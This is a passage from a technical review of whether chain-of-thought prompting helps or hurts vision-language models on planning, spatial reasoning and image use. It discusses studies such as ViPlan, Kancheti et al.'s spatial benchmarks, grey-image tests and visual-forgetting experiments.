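| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 4.0 | 6.7 | +2.7 | 34.7 | 30.7 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 1.3 | 24.0 | +22.7 | 50.7 | 20.0 | −30.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7 | 48.0 | +37.3 | 58.7 | 45.3 | −13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.3 | 8.0 | +6.7 | 4.0 | 8.0 | +4.0 |

Merler and colleagues conclude that CoT brings no consistent benefit, which is a fair summary of both worlds together. But with CoT, six of the seven models improved on Blocksworld, while six of the seven got worse on the household tasks. Each rate comes from a single run of 75 tasks, so a gap of three or four points could easily be luck, though the larger gaps are hard to dismiss.

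Their way of choosing models probably exaggerates the losses somewhat, because they ranked the open models by their scores without CoT, which favours models that happened to do well under direct prompting. The averages over all the models they screened avoid this problem, and they still show CoT raising scores by about 3 points on Blocksworld and lowering them by about 6 on the household tasks. These average changes are smaller partly because many weak models solved almost nothing under either prompt.

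Merler and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2, but only without CoT. It solved 13.3% of the Blocksworld tasks and 54.7% of the household tasks, about the same as GPT-4.1 without CoT. Whether a CoT prompt would have helped it as much as it helped GPT-4.1 is unknown.

### Why the household tasks got worse

This split is the opposite of what one might expect. The household tasks draw on everyday knowledge and give much of the situation in words, whereas Blocksworld requires the model to read exact positions from a picture.

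A test with a blank image suggests an explanation. Merler and colleagues replaced every picture with an empty one and had InternVL3.5 38B plan without CoT. Its success rate on Blocksworld fell from 16% to 4%, but on the household tasks it stayed at 24%. The model could apparently get through many chores on the written information and a general idea of how people do them. (The unchanged average hides a shift, since success on the easiest tasks rose from 44% to 64% while success on the hardest fell from 20% to zero. Harder chores do seem to require looking.)

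When planning directly in the household world, the model can rely on a strong default, much like the default guesses in BedBench's block counts. A rationale can lead the model to depart from that default by introducing its interpretation of the scene, which is often wrong. In a separate part of the experiment, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 98% to 100% of yes-or-no questions about the blocks but only 68% to 74% about the household scenes, where questions such as whether an object is "reachable" or "next to" another can be ambiguous. In one published failure, a model reasoned that a window had no visible gap and must be closed, so the robot tried to open a window that was already open.

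These results mostly fit the earlier formula. On Blocksworld, GPT-4.1 reads the facts correctly but does badly unless it writes them down, so CoT helps. On the household tasks, the facts are unreliable and most of the models already do fairly well answering directly, so CoT hurts. InternVL3.5 38B is an exception, because it read the blocks about as accurately as GPT-4.1, yet CoT cut its success on Blocksworld from 16% to 4%. CoT can therefore hurt a model that reads the facts correctly if it then reasons badly from them.

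Formatting accounts for some of the harm. The models had to write their explanation inside the same structured output as the plan, and an output that the software couldn't parse counted as a failure. Merler and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL 32B and InternVL3.5 38B were especially prone to this. In one case, a model repeated a paragraph about the blocks 24 times until it ran out of tokens. When the researchers raised the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096, Qwen3-VL's success on the household tasks with CoT rose from 20% to 35%, still well below the 50.7% it reached without CoT.

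The effect of CoT also depends on how much planning the model has to justify at once. When models chose only their next action, the average CoT effect across the five open models was −6.1 points on the household tasks, compared with −16.5 for full plans. On Blocksworld it was +7.2, compared with +3.5. Merler and colleagues suggest that current models struggle to keep a long chain of reasoning coherent. But a shorter output is also less likely to break the format, so this comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

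ViPlan tests only the choice of high-level steps because the simulator handles the movements, so its results don't show whether CoT would help a model steer a gripper or point to a drawer handle. The closest evidence is Jin and colleagues' finding that CoT hurt performance on visual grounding, which also requires coordinates. This suggests that verbal reasoning is unlikely to help with low-level control, though drawing a box around an object in a photograph is very different from moving a robot arm.

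### Leaving the planning to software

A VLM can describe the situation in a formal language, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and leave an ordinary planning program to find the actions. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end, and the program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the final ones.

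Merler and colleagues tried one form of this, in which the model answered a yes-or-no question about each possible fact, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the planning program worked from the answers. The five open models solved 47% of the Blocksworld tasks this way, compared with 7% when they wrote the plans themselves. On the household tasks, they solved 4% this way and 39% when they wrote the plans themselves.

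The difference is largely because errors accumulate. A single task can require up to 120 correct answers. If the errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time gets all 120 right in 30% of attempts, and one that is right 98% of the time does so in only 9%. Asking for a rationale before each yes or no changed little, with success going from 47% to 44% on Blocksworld and from 4% to 6% on the household tasks. This is about what one would expect, because answering each question only requires looking at the image.

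He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, instead had the model write the whole description. They tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B on three benchmarks. The first uses simulated blocks. The second has 102 problems with real blocks, with solutions that average 12 moves, and a camera on a robot arm photographed each problem from four angles. The third has 150 household tasks with four to six images each. On all three, both models did clearly better when they wrote the description and the planning program found the solution than when they planned directly.

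The descriptions always followed the language's syntax. When they failed, they left out true facts more often than they added false ones. For example, a model might record that a block is on the table but leave out that nothing is on top of it. A person would infer the missing fact, but the planning program can't, so it may find no plan.

He and colleagues also tried having the models caption the scene before writing the formal description, which is the closest the study comes to a CoT prompt. Captions helped Qwen3-VL, but GPT-5.2 did as well or better without them. He and colleagues take this to mean that extra text can make up for weaker perception. However, the models could write some reasoning first even when not asked for a caption, so the comparison understates any benefit of written reasoning.

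The form of the intermediate text changed which facts the model recorded. In one example, a caption organised around stacks described a blue, orange and purple stack correctly but got a red and yellow one wrong. A list organised by type of relation included every block on the table but missed many facts about which blocks were on top of others.

This experiment doesn't fully support the title's claim that VLMs can't plan. The direct-planning prompt allowed only a list of actions, without reasoning, and the model had to write the entire plan in one attempt. Letting GPT-4.1 reason first raised its success on ViPlan's blocks tasks from 10.7% to 48.0%, so a planner with CoT might have closed much of the gap and is the obvious baseline to add. He et al. themselves suggest that VLMs lag behind text-only models at planning partly because they spend fewer tokens on reasoning.

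Formal description does not always work better than direct planning, as ViPlan's household tasks show. He and colleagues chose images that together showed every object the plan needed, while the robot in ViPlan saw one view at a time. ViPlan's direct planner also got feedback and could revise its plan after every action. These differences probably explain most of the disagreement between the two studies.

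### Writing several plans and choosing one

Another way to use more reasoning in planning is to write many plans and pick the best. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do this for everyday activities such as cooking. They used about 180,000 videos, which other models had turned first into captions and then into step-by-step plans.

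Given the start of an activity and a goal, the model first describes the starting situation and the one it should reach. It then writes a plan, alternating between actions and their consequences. After "Preheat the skillet on the stove", for example, it writes that the skillet goes from cold to hot. In the fast mode, the model writes one plan. In the slow mode, it writes several, and a second, smaller language model called the critic scores each one. Chen and colleagues trained the critic to give low scores to plans that make progress towards the goal and high scores to plans with irrelevant or shuffled steps. The system then selects the plan with the lowest score.

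In a test with 550 comparisons, five people chose the better of two anonymous plans, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Plans the critic selected from 20 candidates scored 1261, those representing the fast mode scored 992, and those from Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger general model, scored 1099. Chen and colleagues report the difference between the two modes as a 27% improvement, but that percentage means little because the ratings start from an arbitrary 1,000. The 269-point gap corresponds to the critic's selections winning about 82% of direct comparisons.

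The true benefit of the slow mode is probably smaller than 269 points, because the baseline may not be an ordinary single plan. The table labels the lower row as the fast mode, but according to the experiment's description, a critic chose the plans with the *highest* cost. If that is right, the table compares the plans the critic rated best with those it rated worst. An ordinary single plan would presumably score somewhere in between.

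Even with a proper baseline, the experiment would measure the value of searching among plans, not the effect of CoT. The fast mode already writes out the state of the world after each action, which Chen and colleagues describe as a kind of internal chain of thought. Neither mode outputs only a list of actions, as direct answering would.

Chen and colleagues also tested the critic with and without the written notes on consequences. They gave it a correct plan followed by irrelevant steps and checked whether it assigned the lowest cost at the point where the goal was complete. It did so 96.9% of the time with the notes and 88.1% without them. On first-person kitchen videos, removing the notes lowered the figure from 90.1% to 64.0%. The notes appear to help a language model judge whether a plan has worked. But the critic had learned from plans that included them, so part of the drop may come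 from the unfamiliar input.

### Keeping track of the world in words or in pictures

The case against verbal reasoning is strongest for spatial planning, where a model has to track where things are as they move. If the state of the world is hard to put in words, the model might do better to generate a picture of it after each step.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, tested this on three tasks in which the model sees a grid and a list of moves and has to predict the outcome. One task is a maze. In another, a robot has to fetch a printer and put it on a table. In the third, FrozenLake, a traveller has to avoid holes in the ice. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent. For the last row, a pipeline gave GPT-4o pictures of the intermediate states.

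| GPT-4o | Maze | Printer | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.0 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| CoT | 73.9 | 46.8 | 46.6 |
| CoT effect, in points | +2.9 | +1.0 | −3.1 |
| With pictures | 85.6 | 64.4 | 80.2 |

These CoT effects are better measured than most because each task has more than 1,200 questions, but they are close to zero. Pictures helped far more than written reasoning did.

The results change once a model is trained on the tasks. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that can produce both text and images on thousands of examples of each task. It got about 72% right on the maze and printer tasks when trained to answer directly, and more than 95% on both when trained to write out coordinates and the layout of the grid first. The two versions were trained separately, so this is not strictly a CoT effect. A version that generated a picture after each step scored 93.0%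 on the maze and 95.1% on the printer task, so text worked at least as well as pictures on these tasks.

On FrozenLake, by contrast, the text version did worse than direct answering, while the version with pictures reached 85.6%, seven points above direct answering. About 91% of the text version's mistakes came from writing down the wrong coordinates for holes, so its rationales failed mainly because the model recorded the situation wrongly. The text version's accuracy fell from 94.0% on three-by-three grids to 39.1% on six-by-six grids. FrozenLake's rules are as easy to put in words as a maze's, but it has more things to locate and more detailed pictures.

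Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, offer a theory of when pictures should help. They treat reasoning as alternating between a step $r_i$, such as "move the box right", and a record $o_i$ of how the world looks afterwards, in words or as a picture. For a chain with $H$ steps before the answer $A$, they show that

$$D(A) \le \sum_{i=1}^{H+1} D(r_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{H} D(o_i)$$

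Here $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities are, on average, from those of an ideal reasoner, given everything that came before, and $r_{H+1}$ is the answer itself. The first sum covers mistakes in reasoning and the second covers mistakes in recording the world. A model that keeps no record avoids the second kind of mistake, but must infer the current state internally at every step, which makes the reasoning harder.

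Wu and colleagues also show that a record can reduce uncertainty about the next step only as far as it captures the state of the world, and only as far as the step depends on that state. Two coordinates fully specify a model's position in a maze, but they would capture very little about a folded sheet of paper. The theory doesn't predict which kind of record a given model will get right, so that has to be tested by experiment.

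Wu and colleagues trained BAGEL, an open model that generates both text and images, on seven tasks. They varied whether its rationale recorded the state of the world in pictures, in text (as coordinates or grids of symbols), or not at all. Pictures worked better for folding and unfolding paper, following a bouncing ball, tracking objects as they are added, removed or changed, and working out how a stack of cubes looks from another side. On paper folding, the model using pictures matched the model using text with less than a quarter as many training examples.

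The cube task shows why pictures worked better than text. When the researchers checked the intermediate views, ignoring colour, almost none of those written as symbols were correct, while more than half of the generated pictures were. About half the questions required only a mirror image of a view the model already had. Further training by reinforcement learning improved every version, but the gap between pictures and text remained. After comparable training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can only write text, performed similarly to BAGEL's text versions, so weak verbal skills in BAGEL don't explain its better results with pictures.

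Pictures did not clearly improve results on the two tasks most like planning, which were finding a way through a maze and pushing a box to a target in the puzzle game Sokoban. On the maze, the version that recorded no positions did best by a small margin. To find out how it managed this, Wu and colleagues hid the coordinates in its rationale and trained small classifiers to recover them from the model's internal states. The classifiers were almost perfect on five-by-five mazes, so the model was keeping track of its position without writing it down.

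The case for pictures in planning is limited. They helped mostly with geometry and physical motion, and on FrozenLake with reading a crowded grid, whereas text or no record at all was enough for simple mazes. The results also depend on training for each task, since generated pictures didn't reliably beat text in Zeller and colleagues' puzzles. Every version of BAGEL wrote some kind of rationale, so the experiment can't show whether any way of reasoning beats direct answering.

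### Where the gain is documented and where it is assumed

For planning, the best-documented gains from written reasoning come from small environments that a few exact facts fully describe, such as ViPlan's blocks and Li and colleagues' mazes. For everyday knowledge and household tasks, the gain is mostly assumed, and the direct comparisons here are evidence against it. Written reasoning does improve answers to science questions, but the evidence doesn't show that knowledge is the reason.

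The most useful missing comparison would test both prompts on the same planning task, presented once as an image and once as a complete description in words. ViPlan could support this with little extra work because its simulator already holds the true state of every object. If CoT helped on the household tasks once the model had an accurate description, the loss would probably be due to misreading the image. If CoT still hurt performance, the explanation would have to be that writing out reasons disrupts a routine the model already handles well, which would be a much more serious problem for the idea that CoT suits planning.

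## Whether the loss extends to ordinary spatial questions

ViPlan's household tasks sometimes depended on whether one object was "next to" another, and GPT-4.1 often misjudged such relations even though they are easy to describe. The results on faces and bird species leave open the possibility that CoT hurts only when visual details are hard to put into words. Ordinary spatial questions can test this, because a sentence like "the cup is left of the box" contains all the information needed to answer a question about left and right. If CoT also lowers accuracy on direction, depth, size and viewpoint, difficulty describing the image can't be the whole cause.

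### Thirteen benchmarks and two prompts

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues ran the broadest test, in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, evaluating seventeen models on thirteen multiple-choice benchmarks. The base prompt described the model as a spatial-reasoning assistant solving a user's question. The CoT prompt added an instruction to write out its thinking before the final answer. A text-only judge model then read each response and identified the chosen option, which avoids the weakness of FaceXBench's search for option letters.

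Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.68% with the base prompt and 59.68% with CoT, an effect of −3.0 points. It lost accuracy on eleven of the thirteen benchmarks. The table shows eight of the benchmarks, and its last column averages the effect over the study's seven open ordinary models, which range from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Mainly about | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, base prompt (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CoT (%) | Effect, in points | Average effect, seven models |
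|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench 3D | depth and distance | 83.8 | 76.1 | −7.7 | −4.4 |
| RealWorldQA | relations and locations in everyday scenes | 69.0 | 63.1 | −6.0 | −3.4 |
| OmniSpatial | relations, motion, viewpoint | 45.2 | 40.4 | −4.8 | −1.4 |
| MindCube | one scene from several views | 35.1 | 30.8 | −4.3 | −4.6 |
| VSR | relations between objects | 85.4 | 81.8 | −3.6 | −2.5 |
| CV-Bench 2D | counting and relations | 77.2 | 75.9 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
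| MMSI-Bench | questions over several images | 26.9 | 27.5 | +0.6 | −4.2 |
| 3DSRBench | 3D location and orientation | 55.4 | 57.1 | +1.7 | −0.3 |

All seven models lost accuracy on average, by between 0.6 and 4.5 points, and CoT scored lower in 69 of their 91 pairs of results. Kancheti and colleagues put the average loss at 3 points, but for these seven it is 2.5. The two smallest losses came from InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, which scored 42.8% and 38.3% with the base prompt. Random guessing would score 38.8%, so these two had little to lose. (The GPT models in the study moved by little more than a point in either direction.)

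*Thinking in Space* (2024), an early benchmark of spatial questions about video, found that CoT lowered average performance by about 4%. The loss therefore extends to questions whose answers are easy to name, though it is much smaller than the double-digit losses on faces.

### Direction, depth and size

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores on CV-Bench by an average of 0.9 points in the half that tests counting and relations in the picture plane, and by 4.4 points in the half that tests depth and distance. Vocabulary doesn't explain the gap, because "closer" is as easy a word as "left".

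Zhang found a similar division in natural images. On 767 questions from BLINK and 3DSRBench, the CoT effect was between −0.5 and +1.3 points for six of seven open models. On the 324 depth questions among them, six of the seven lost between 2.2 and 5.6 points. The seventh, Phi-3.5-Vision, wrote empty rationales on the BLINK questions, so its effect of zero is uninformative. Five of the six models with depth losses must therefore have gained 1 to 5 points on the other 443 questions.

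This suggests that the effect depends on how reliably a model judges the relation it writes down, the $r$ in the earlier formula. In Zhang's sentence-by-sentence account, most of the losses on drawn shapes occur in that judgment or in the conclusion after it.

There is much less evidence on size. Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *SpatiaLab*, gave two models 25 multiple-choice questions about size and scale. CoT lowered InternVL3-78B's accuracy by 12 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12, a change of three questions in each case. They also conclude that orientation is the only category where CoT gives consistent gains, but in their results Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the multiple-choice orientation questions fell from 56% to 24% with CoT.

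Gemini's accuracy across all 150 multiple-choice questions fell from 54.7% to 36.7%, then rose to 57.3% when Wasi and colleagues had it review its own reasoning. Since the review reversed the whole loss, the model probably hadn't simply misread the pictures.

In some tests, reasoning step by step improved spatial scores. In *SpatialTree* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.8 with its thinking mode off and 39.0 with it on. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 41.4 to 50.1, gaining 11.2 points on relations and 14.6 on locating things, but none on orientation. Google trained these models to use that mode, which may be why it helped more than a CoT prompt did in *SpatiaLab*. But a prompt also helped in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Ready for Omnidirectional Spatial Reasoning?* (2025), where asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to think step by step improved its results on most tasks.

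### Viewpoint

Results on questions about how a scene looks from another viewpoint are harder to interpret, because many models can barely answer them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 35.1% on MindCube with the base prompt, and still scored 32.1% when Kancheti and colleagues replaced the photographs with plain grey images. The 4.3-point drop with chain-of-thought prompting therefore can't reflect much loss of spatial skill.

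*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests models on spatial relations in real indoor scenes as they stand, after someone moves or removes one object, and after the whole layout rotates. Compared with direct answering, CoT had no consistent effect across six models. It improved Qwen3.7-Plus on the rotated layouts and hurt it on the other two forms, but did the reverse for Qwen3-VL-4B.

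Supplying the scene's geometry as text made a much larger difference, raising accuracy by 30.7 points for the commercial models and 10.9 for the open ones, all of which were already using a CoT prompt. Most of these models could reason about the layout once they had it, so the harder step was working it out from the photographs.

A well-chosen intermediate question can also help. In the Director Task, a person called the director sits across a table of blocks, and a partition hides one block from the director. The model has to pick the block the director means. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) cites an earlier experiment of this kind with nine models, in which first asking which blocks the director could see raised the share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. An ordinary CoT prompt leaves the model to find that intermediate step itself.

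Training can have a similar effect. *VIEW2SPACE* (2026) uses scenes captured from a few widely separated camera positions. Prompting existing models to think did not help and sometimes hurt. *VIEW2SPACE* then trained Qwen3-VL-4B without rationales, with ordinary rationales, and with rationales that also give a box around each key object. Ordinary rationales raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 36.5% to 59.6%, but brought little gain on counting or locating objects. Rationales with boxes improved results across the tasks and more than quadrupled the score for locating objects. This favours the view that current training is to blame, though the small gains from ordinary rationales on counting and locating show that more reasoning text alone doesn't fix perception.

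### Reasoning models and their base model

Using the models' own CoT prompts, Kancheti and colleagues tested the eight open reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Seven scored below the 62.68% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached with the base prompt. The eighth, Vision-G1, scored 0.6 points higher.

ThinkLite fell short by only 0.07 points and GThinker by 0.16, which are practically ties. R1-Onevision fell short by 15.8 points, and the other four by 1.6 to 3.8. Six of the eight reasoning models beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B with CoT (59.68%), so their training seems to have reduced the harm from CoT without making it better than answering directly.

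The researchers also gave each reasoning model the base prompt without the thinking instruction. Six of the eight then did better, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. GThinker did 23.1 points worse because its output broke down. On many questions it wrote a marker that opens a tool call, then blank lines until it hit the limit. This failure inflates the average CoT effect, which is about +2 points across all eight models but −0.8 without GThinker.

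### What the models do with a blank image

To see how much the models could guess from the text, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a uniform grey one and asked the same questions. In a second test, they kept the grey image and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which counted as the correct answer. The table gives averages over the thirteen benchmarks, in per cent. All the reasoning models used CoT.

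| Model | Accuracy with real images | Accuracy with grey images | Chose "cannot determine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, base prompt | 62.7 | 38.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CoT | 59.7 | 37.5 | 43.4 |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0 | 41.3 | 47.7 |
| ThinkLite | 62.6 | 42.5 | 36.0 |
| ViGoRL | 60.7 | 43.2 | 31.0 |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 25.3 |
| TreeVGR | 61.1 | 41.9 | 11.4 |
| R1-Onevision | 46.9 | 28.1 | 11.2 |
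| Vision-R1 | 58.9 | 41.2 | 7.3 |
| GThinker | 62.5 | 44.2 | 5.6 |

With grey images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about as well as random guessing under both prompts. Most of the reasoning models scored a few points higher, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the wording of questions. Part of that advantage may come only from guessing more often. Two-thirds of GThinker's lead over its base model comes from OmniSpatial and CV-Bench 2D, where the base model scored 15.3% and 29.1%, perhaps because it often did not pick an option.

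In the second test, CoT cut the base model's rate of choosing "cannot determine" by 33 points, and four reasoning models chose it less than 12% of the time. In one example, ViGoRL was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. It described the cave entrance as lower than the trees, gave coordinates for both, and answered "below". *MIRAGE* (2026) found that such descriptions of missing images look no different from descriptions of real ones, so a reader can't tell from a rationale whether it is based on an image.

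This is good evidence that a model can write a detailed visual rationale from the question alone, and that a CoT prompt makes it more likely to do so. It doesn't show that the model ignores real images, which raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 24.1 points with the base prompt and by 22.2 with CoT. Across the reasoning models, choosing "cannot determine" more often did not go with higher accuracy. GThinker almost never chose it, yet scored higher on real images than VL-Rethinker, which chose it most often.

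Some of the low rates may come from the prompts. ViGoRL's prompt includes an instruction to select the most relevant option if the answer is unclear, and the prompt for OmniSpatial includes one not to reply that there is insufficient information. But R1-Onevision used the generic CoT prompt, which has no such instruction, and still chose "cannot determine" only 11.2% of the time. The test also has no control that pairs the extra option with real images, so it is unknown how often the base model would choose "cannot determine" when it could see the answer.

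Models also differ in how often they answer without the image. When *OneScene-Bench* (2026) removed the images, three open models never declined to answer. Gemma-4-31B declined 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found that 28 models acknowledged a missing image in 9.2% of cases. According to the paper, this alone doesn't prove hallucination, because the prompt asks for an answer and the text contains clues.

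### How far to trust a loss of three points

Kancheti and colleagues ran each test three times, but the models always chose the most probable next token, so the runs hardly differed and their spread doesn't measure the uncertainty from having a limited set of questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's loss of 2.8 points on V*Bench is about five of the 191 questions. The average also gives V*Bench the same weight as 3DSRBench, which has 5,200 questions and showed a gain. Weighting by the number of questions would shrink the model's average loss from 3.0 points to a little under 2. The best reason to believe the loss is real is that it recurs across so many models and benchmarks.

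The base prompt also isn't strictly direct answering, because it doesn't forbid reasoning before the answer. Lawrence and colleagues' results on birds and flowers showed how much that difference can matter. The wording of the CoT prompt matters too. GThinker scored 62.5% with its own CoT prompt and 59.6% with a simple one, a gap as large as the effect in question.

InternVL3.5-38B's large loss on MMSI-Bench looks like a failure to produce usable answers. With CoT, its score fell from 30.6% to 12.7%, whereas most models get about 25% when shown a grey image. Poor perception alone would have left it scoring about as well as guessing. MMSI-Bench and MindCube together account for more than half of the model's total loss, and excluding them reduces its average loss from 4.5 points across thirteen benchmarks to 2.2 across eleven.

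Some of these questions are partly answerable without the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, gave CV-Bench's questions and options to Qwen2-7B, a text-only model. It scored 47.3%, and 60.3% after training on the text and answers of other questions from the same benchmark. For example, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them. A rationale could lead a model away from such patterns, as it may have led models away from default guesses on BedBench's block counts.

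On CV-Bench 3D, CoT lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 7.7 points with the real images. With grey images, the model scored 55.9% with the base prompt and 58.4% with CoT, so the loss doesn't seem to come from CoT making it worse at guessing from the text.

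## Whether long reasoning makes the model stop using the image

On CV-Bench 3D, CoT lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy with real images but not with grey ones, so writing a rationale seems to make the model worse at using the image. One possible explanation, known as visual forgetting, is that the model relies less on the image as its rationale grows.

The idea is that a model can usually continue from text it has already written more easily than it can go back to the image. Suppose a model reads a bar in a chart as 45 when it is 54, then needs the value again three steps later. The visual tokens are still available, but the model copies 45 from its own text, so the error goes uncorrected. Longer reasoning makes this worse because more text competes with the image and more steps depend on the misreading.

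Visual forgetting would explain why CoT hurts on questions like which object is closer, where the answer is easy to put in words. But forgetting should increase as reasoning gets longer, and some drops in accuracy come from rationales too short for much forgetting. For example, Zhu and colleagues' model became less accurate when they rewarded it for writing 60 to 80 characters.

### Accuracy as the rationale grows

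Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) make the main case for visual forgetting in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* They tested R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. To measure the effect of reasoning length, they cut each rationale off at a comma, full stop or line break and prompted the model to answer immediately. A cut at 0% amounts to direct answering, and a cut at 100% keeps the full rationale. The model and the question stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the extra reasoning.

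Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off and began to fall. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on reading the image, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, losing most of the earlier gain. The models still did no worse with a full rationale than with none, so the experiment shows that reasoning can run too long, but not the kind of loss that Kancheti and colleagues found on spatial questions.

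Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 sort Vision-R1's wrong answers by main cause, and it classed 55% as perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33% as logic errors. They report that answering earlier would have fixed 32% of the perception errors. That figure is generous because an error counts as fixable if the model answers correctly at any of several cut points, which gives a guessing model many chances. With four fixed cut points, the model recovered 15.4% of errors, and no single cut recovered more than 8.8%. These figures also leave out questions that the model got right with the full rationale but would have got wrong by answering earlier. The accuracy curve includes both the gains and the losses from answering early, and it shows a net loss of about 2 points after its peak.

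The error counts don't show when each misreading happened, and misreading the chart in the first sentence isn't evidence that long reasoning made the model stop using the image. Reasoning late in the response can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the image, for example if the model reworks a correct calculation and gets it wrong.

The rationales weren't very long. Vision-R1's averaged 291 tokens and R1-OneVision's 265, or roughly 200 words each. On BedBench, where rationales could be much longer, the extra length didn't make models worse at counting colours.

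### How often the rationale returns to the image

Jin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the text that models write. They divided each rationale into ten segments with equal numbers of tokens and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model re-examined the image, as in "Let me double-check the image", or its reasoning, as in "Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong". On MathVista, models re-examined their reasoning more often up to the middle of the rationale and less often after that, but they re-examined the image less and less throughout.

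Part of this decline comes from the definition, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to also count any active description of the image, such as noting a red circle next to a box. A good solution to a geometry problem describes the diagram at the start and does the algebra at the end, so it would show the same decline. The decline is a problem only if the later steps needed another look at the diagram.

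In another test, Jin and colleagues covered the crucial part of each image with a mosaic. The models then rechecked both the image and their reasoning more often, but they seldom declined to answer. Similarly, several reasoning models almost never chose "cannot determine" in the grey-image test. Jin and colleagues' prompt may be partly responsible for their result, since for mathematics questions it requires a final answer in a box. In one published example, OpenAI's o3 did decline after zooming in on the covered area and finding too little detail.

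In the mosaic test, models re-examined the image more when part of it was hidden. Simple visual forgetting, in which models use the image less as they write, doesn't easily explain this. The models seem to have detected that something was wrong and answered anyway, which is a different failure from forgetting.

### What falling attention can and can't show

At each step, the language model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that controls how much that token contributes to the next one. The weights add up to 1, so researchers can sum those on the visual tokens to get the image's share. Tian and colleagues plotted this share for Vision-R1 on one MathVerse question and found that it fell to almost nothing. Jin and colleagues found that attention in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, also shifted increasingly from the image to the model's own rationale on mathematics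 and logic problems. They report heat maps but no summary figures, so it is hard to tell how large the shift was.

Some of the fall is simple arithmetic. If $V$ is the number of visual tokens, $T$ the number of text tokens, and $w$ the average weight on a visual token relative to a text token, then

$$\text{image share} = \frac{wV}{wV + T}$$

Suppose the question has 50 tokens and the image gets 20% of the attention when the model starts to write. Then $wV$ is 12.5. After a rationale of 300 tokens, the image's share is 12.5 / 362.5, or 3.4%, even though the model still weights each visual token the same relative to the text. The growing text alone could therefore explain a drop from 20% to 3%.

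If the image gets a smaller share of attention, it directly contributes less to the next token. But the model may have already extracted the information it needs. When it writes "the bar reaches 54", the vectors for those words carry information from the image, so the model uses the image indirectly when it attends to them. This only does harm if the text is wrong or leaves something out.

An intervention avoids this problem by changing what the model can see and measuring whether the answer changes. If hiding the image halfway through a rationale lowers accuracy, the model was still using the image. If showing the image again raises accuracy, the model was missing visual information it could have used.

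### Showing the image again

Tian and colleagues tried inserting either a smaller copy of the image or a sentence such as "I need to see the image" at four roughly evenly spaced points in the model's rationale. Both made attention to the image jump immediately. The table gives average accuracy over ten benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | With prompts to look | With the image shown again |
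|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 51.7 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.7 |

Showing the image again raised accuracy by 1.5 points for VLAA-Thinker and 1.3 for Vision-R1. The prompts to look added 0.6 points for each model without providing any new visual information. A little under half of the gain may therefore come from interrupting the model and getting it to check its work. A blank or unrelated image inserted at the same places would have been a better control.

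If forgetting were the main problem, the gain should be larger on the general benchmarks, which depend more on the image, than on the mathematics and logic ones. It was for VLAA-Thinker, which gained an average of 2.0 points on the four general benchmarks and 1.3 on the six mathematics and logic ones. For Vision-R1, the gains were nearly equal, at 1.4 and 1.3. A gain of 1.5 points is good evidence that the image still held useful information, but it is too small to support Tian and colleagues' conclusion that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause that keeps reasoning from reaching its potential on images. Zhang found that showing the image again barely helps after short rationales.

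### Rewarding the model for keeping track of the image

Tian and colleagues then developed a training method called VAPO (Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization), which adds a third reward to the usual two for the right answer and the right format. GPT-5 first writes 20 short claims about each training image, half of them true, without seeing the question. During training, the program cuts the model's rationale at 20 random points, adds a claim at each one, and has the model judge whether it is true. With $s_k = 1$ for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, the perception reward is

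$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

where $a_k$ is the position of the cut and $T$ is the length of the rationale. A judgement at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the beginning. The model receives this reward, multiplied by 0.1, only if its final answer is correct, so it can't profit from judging claims well while getting the question wrong.

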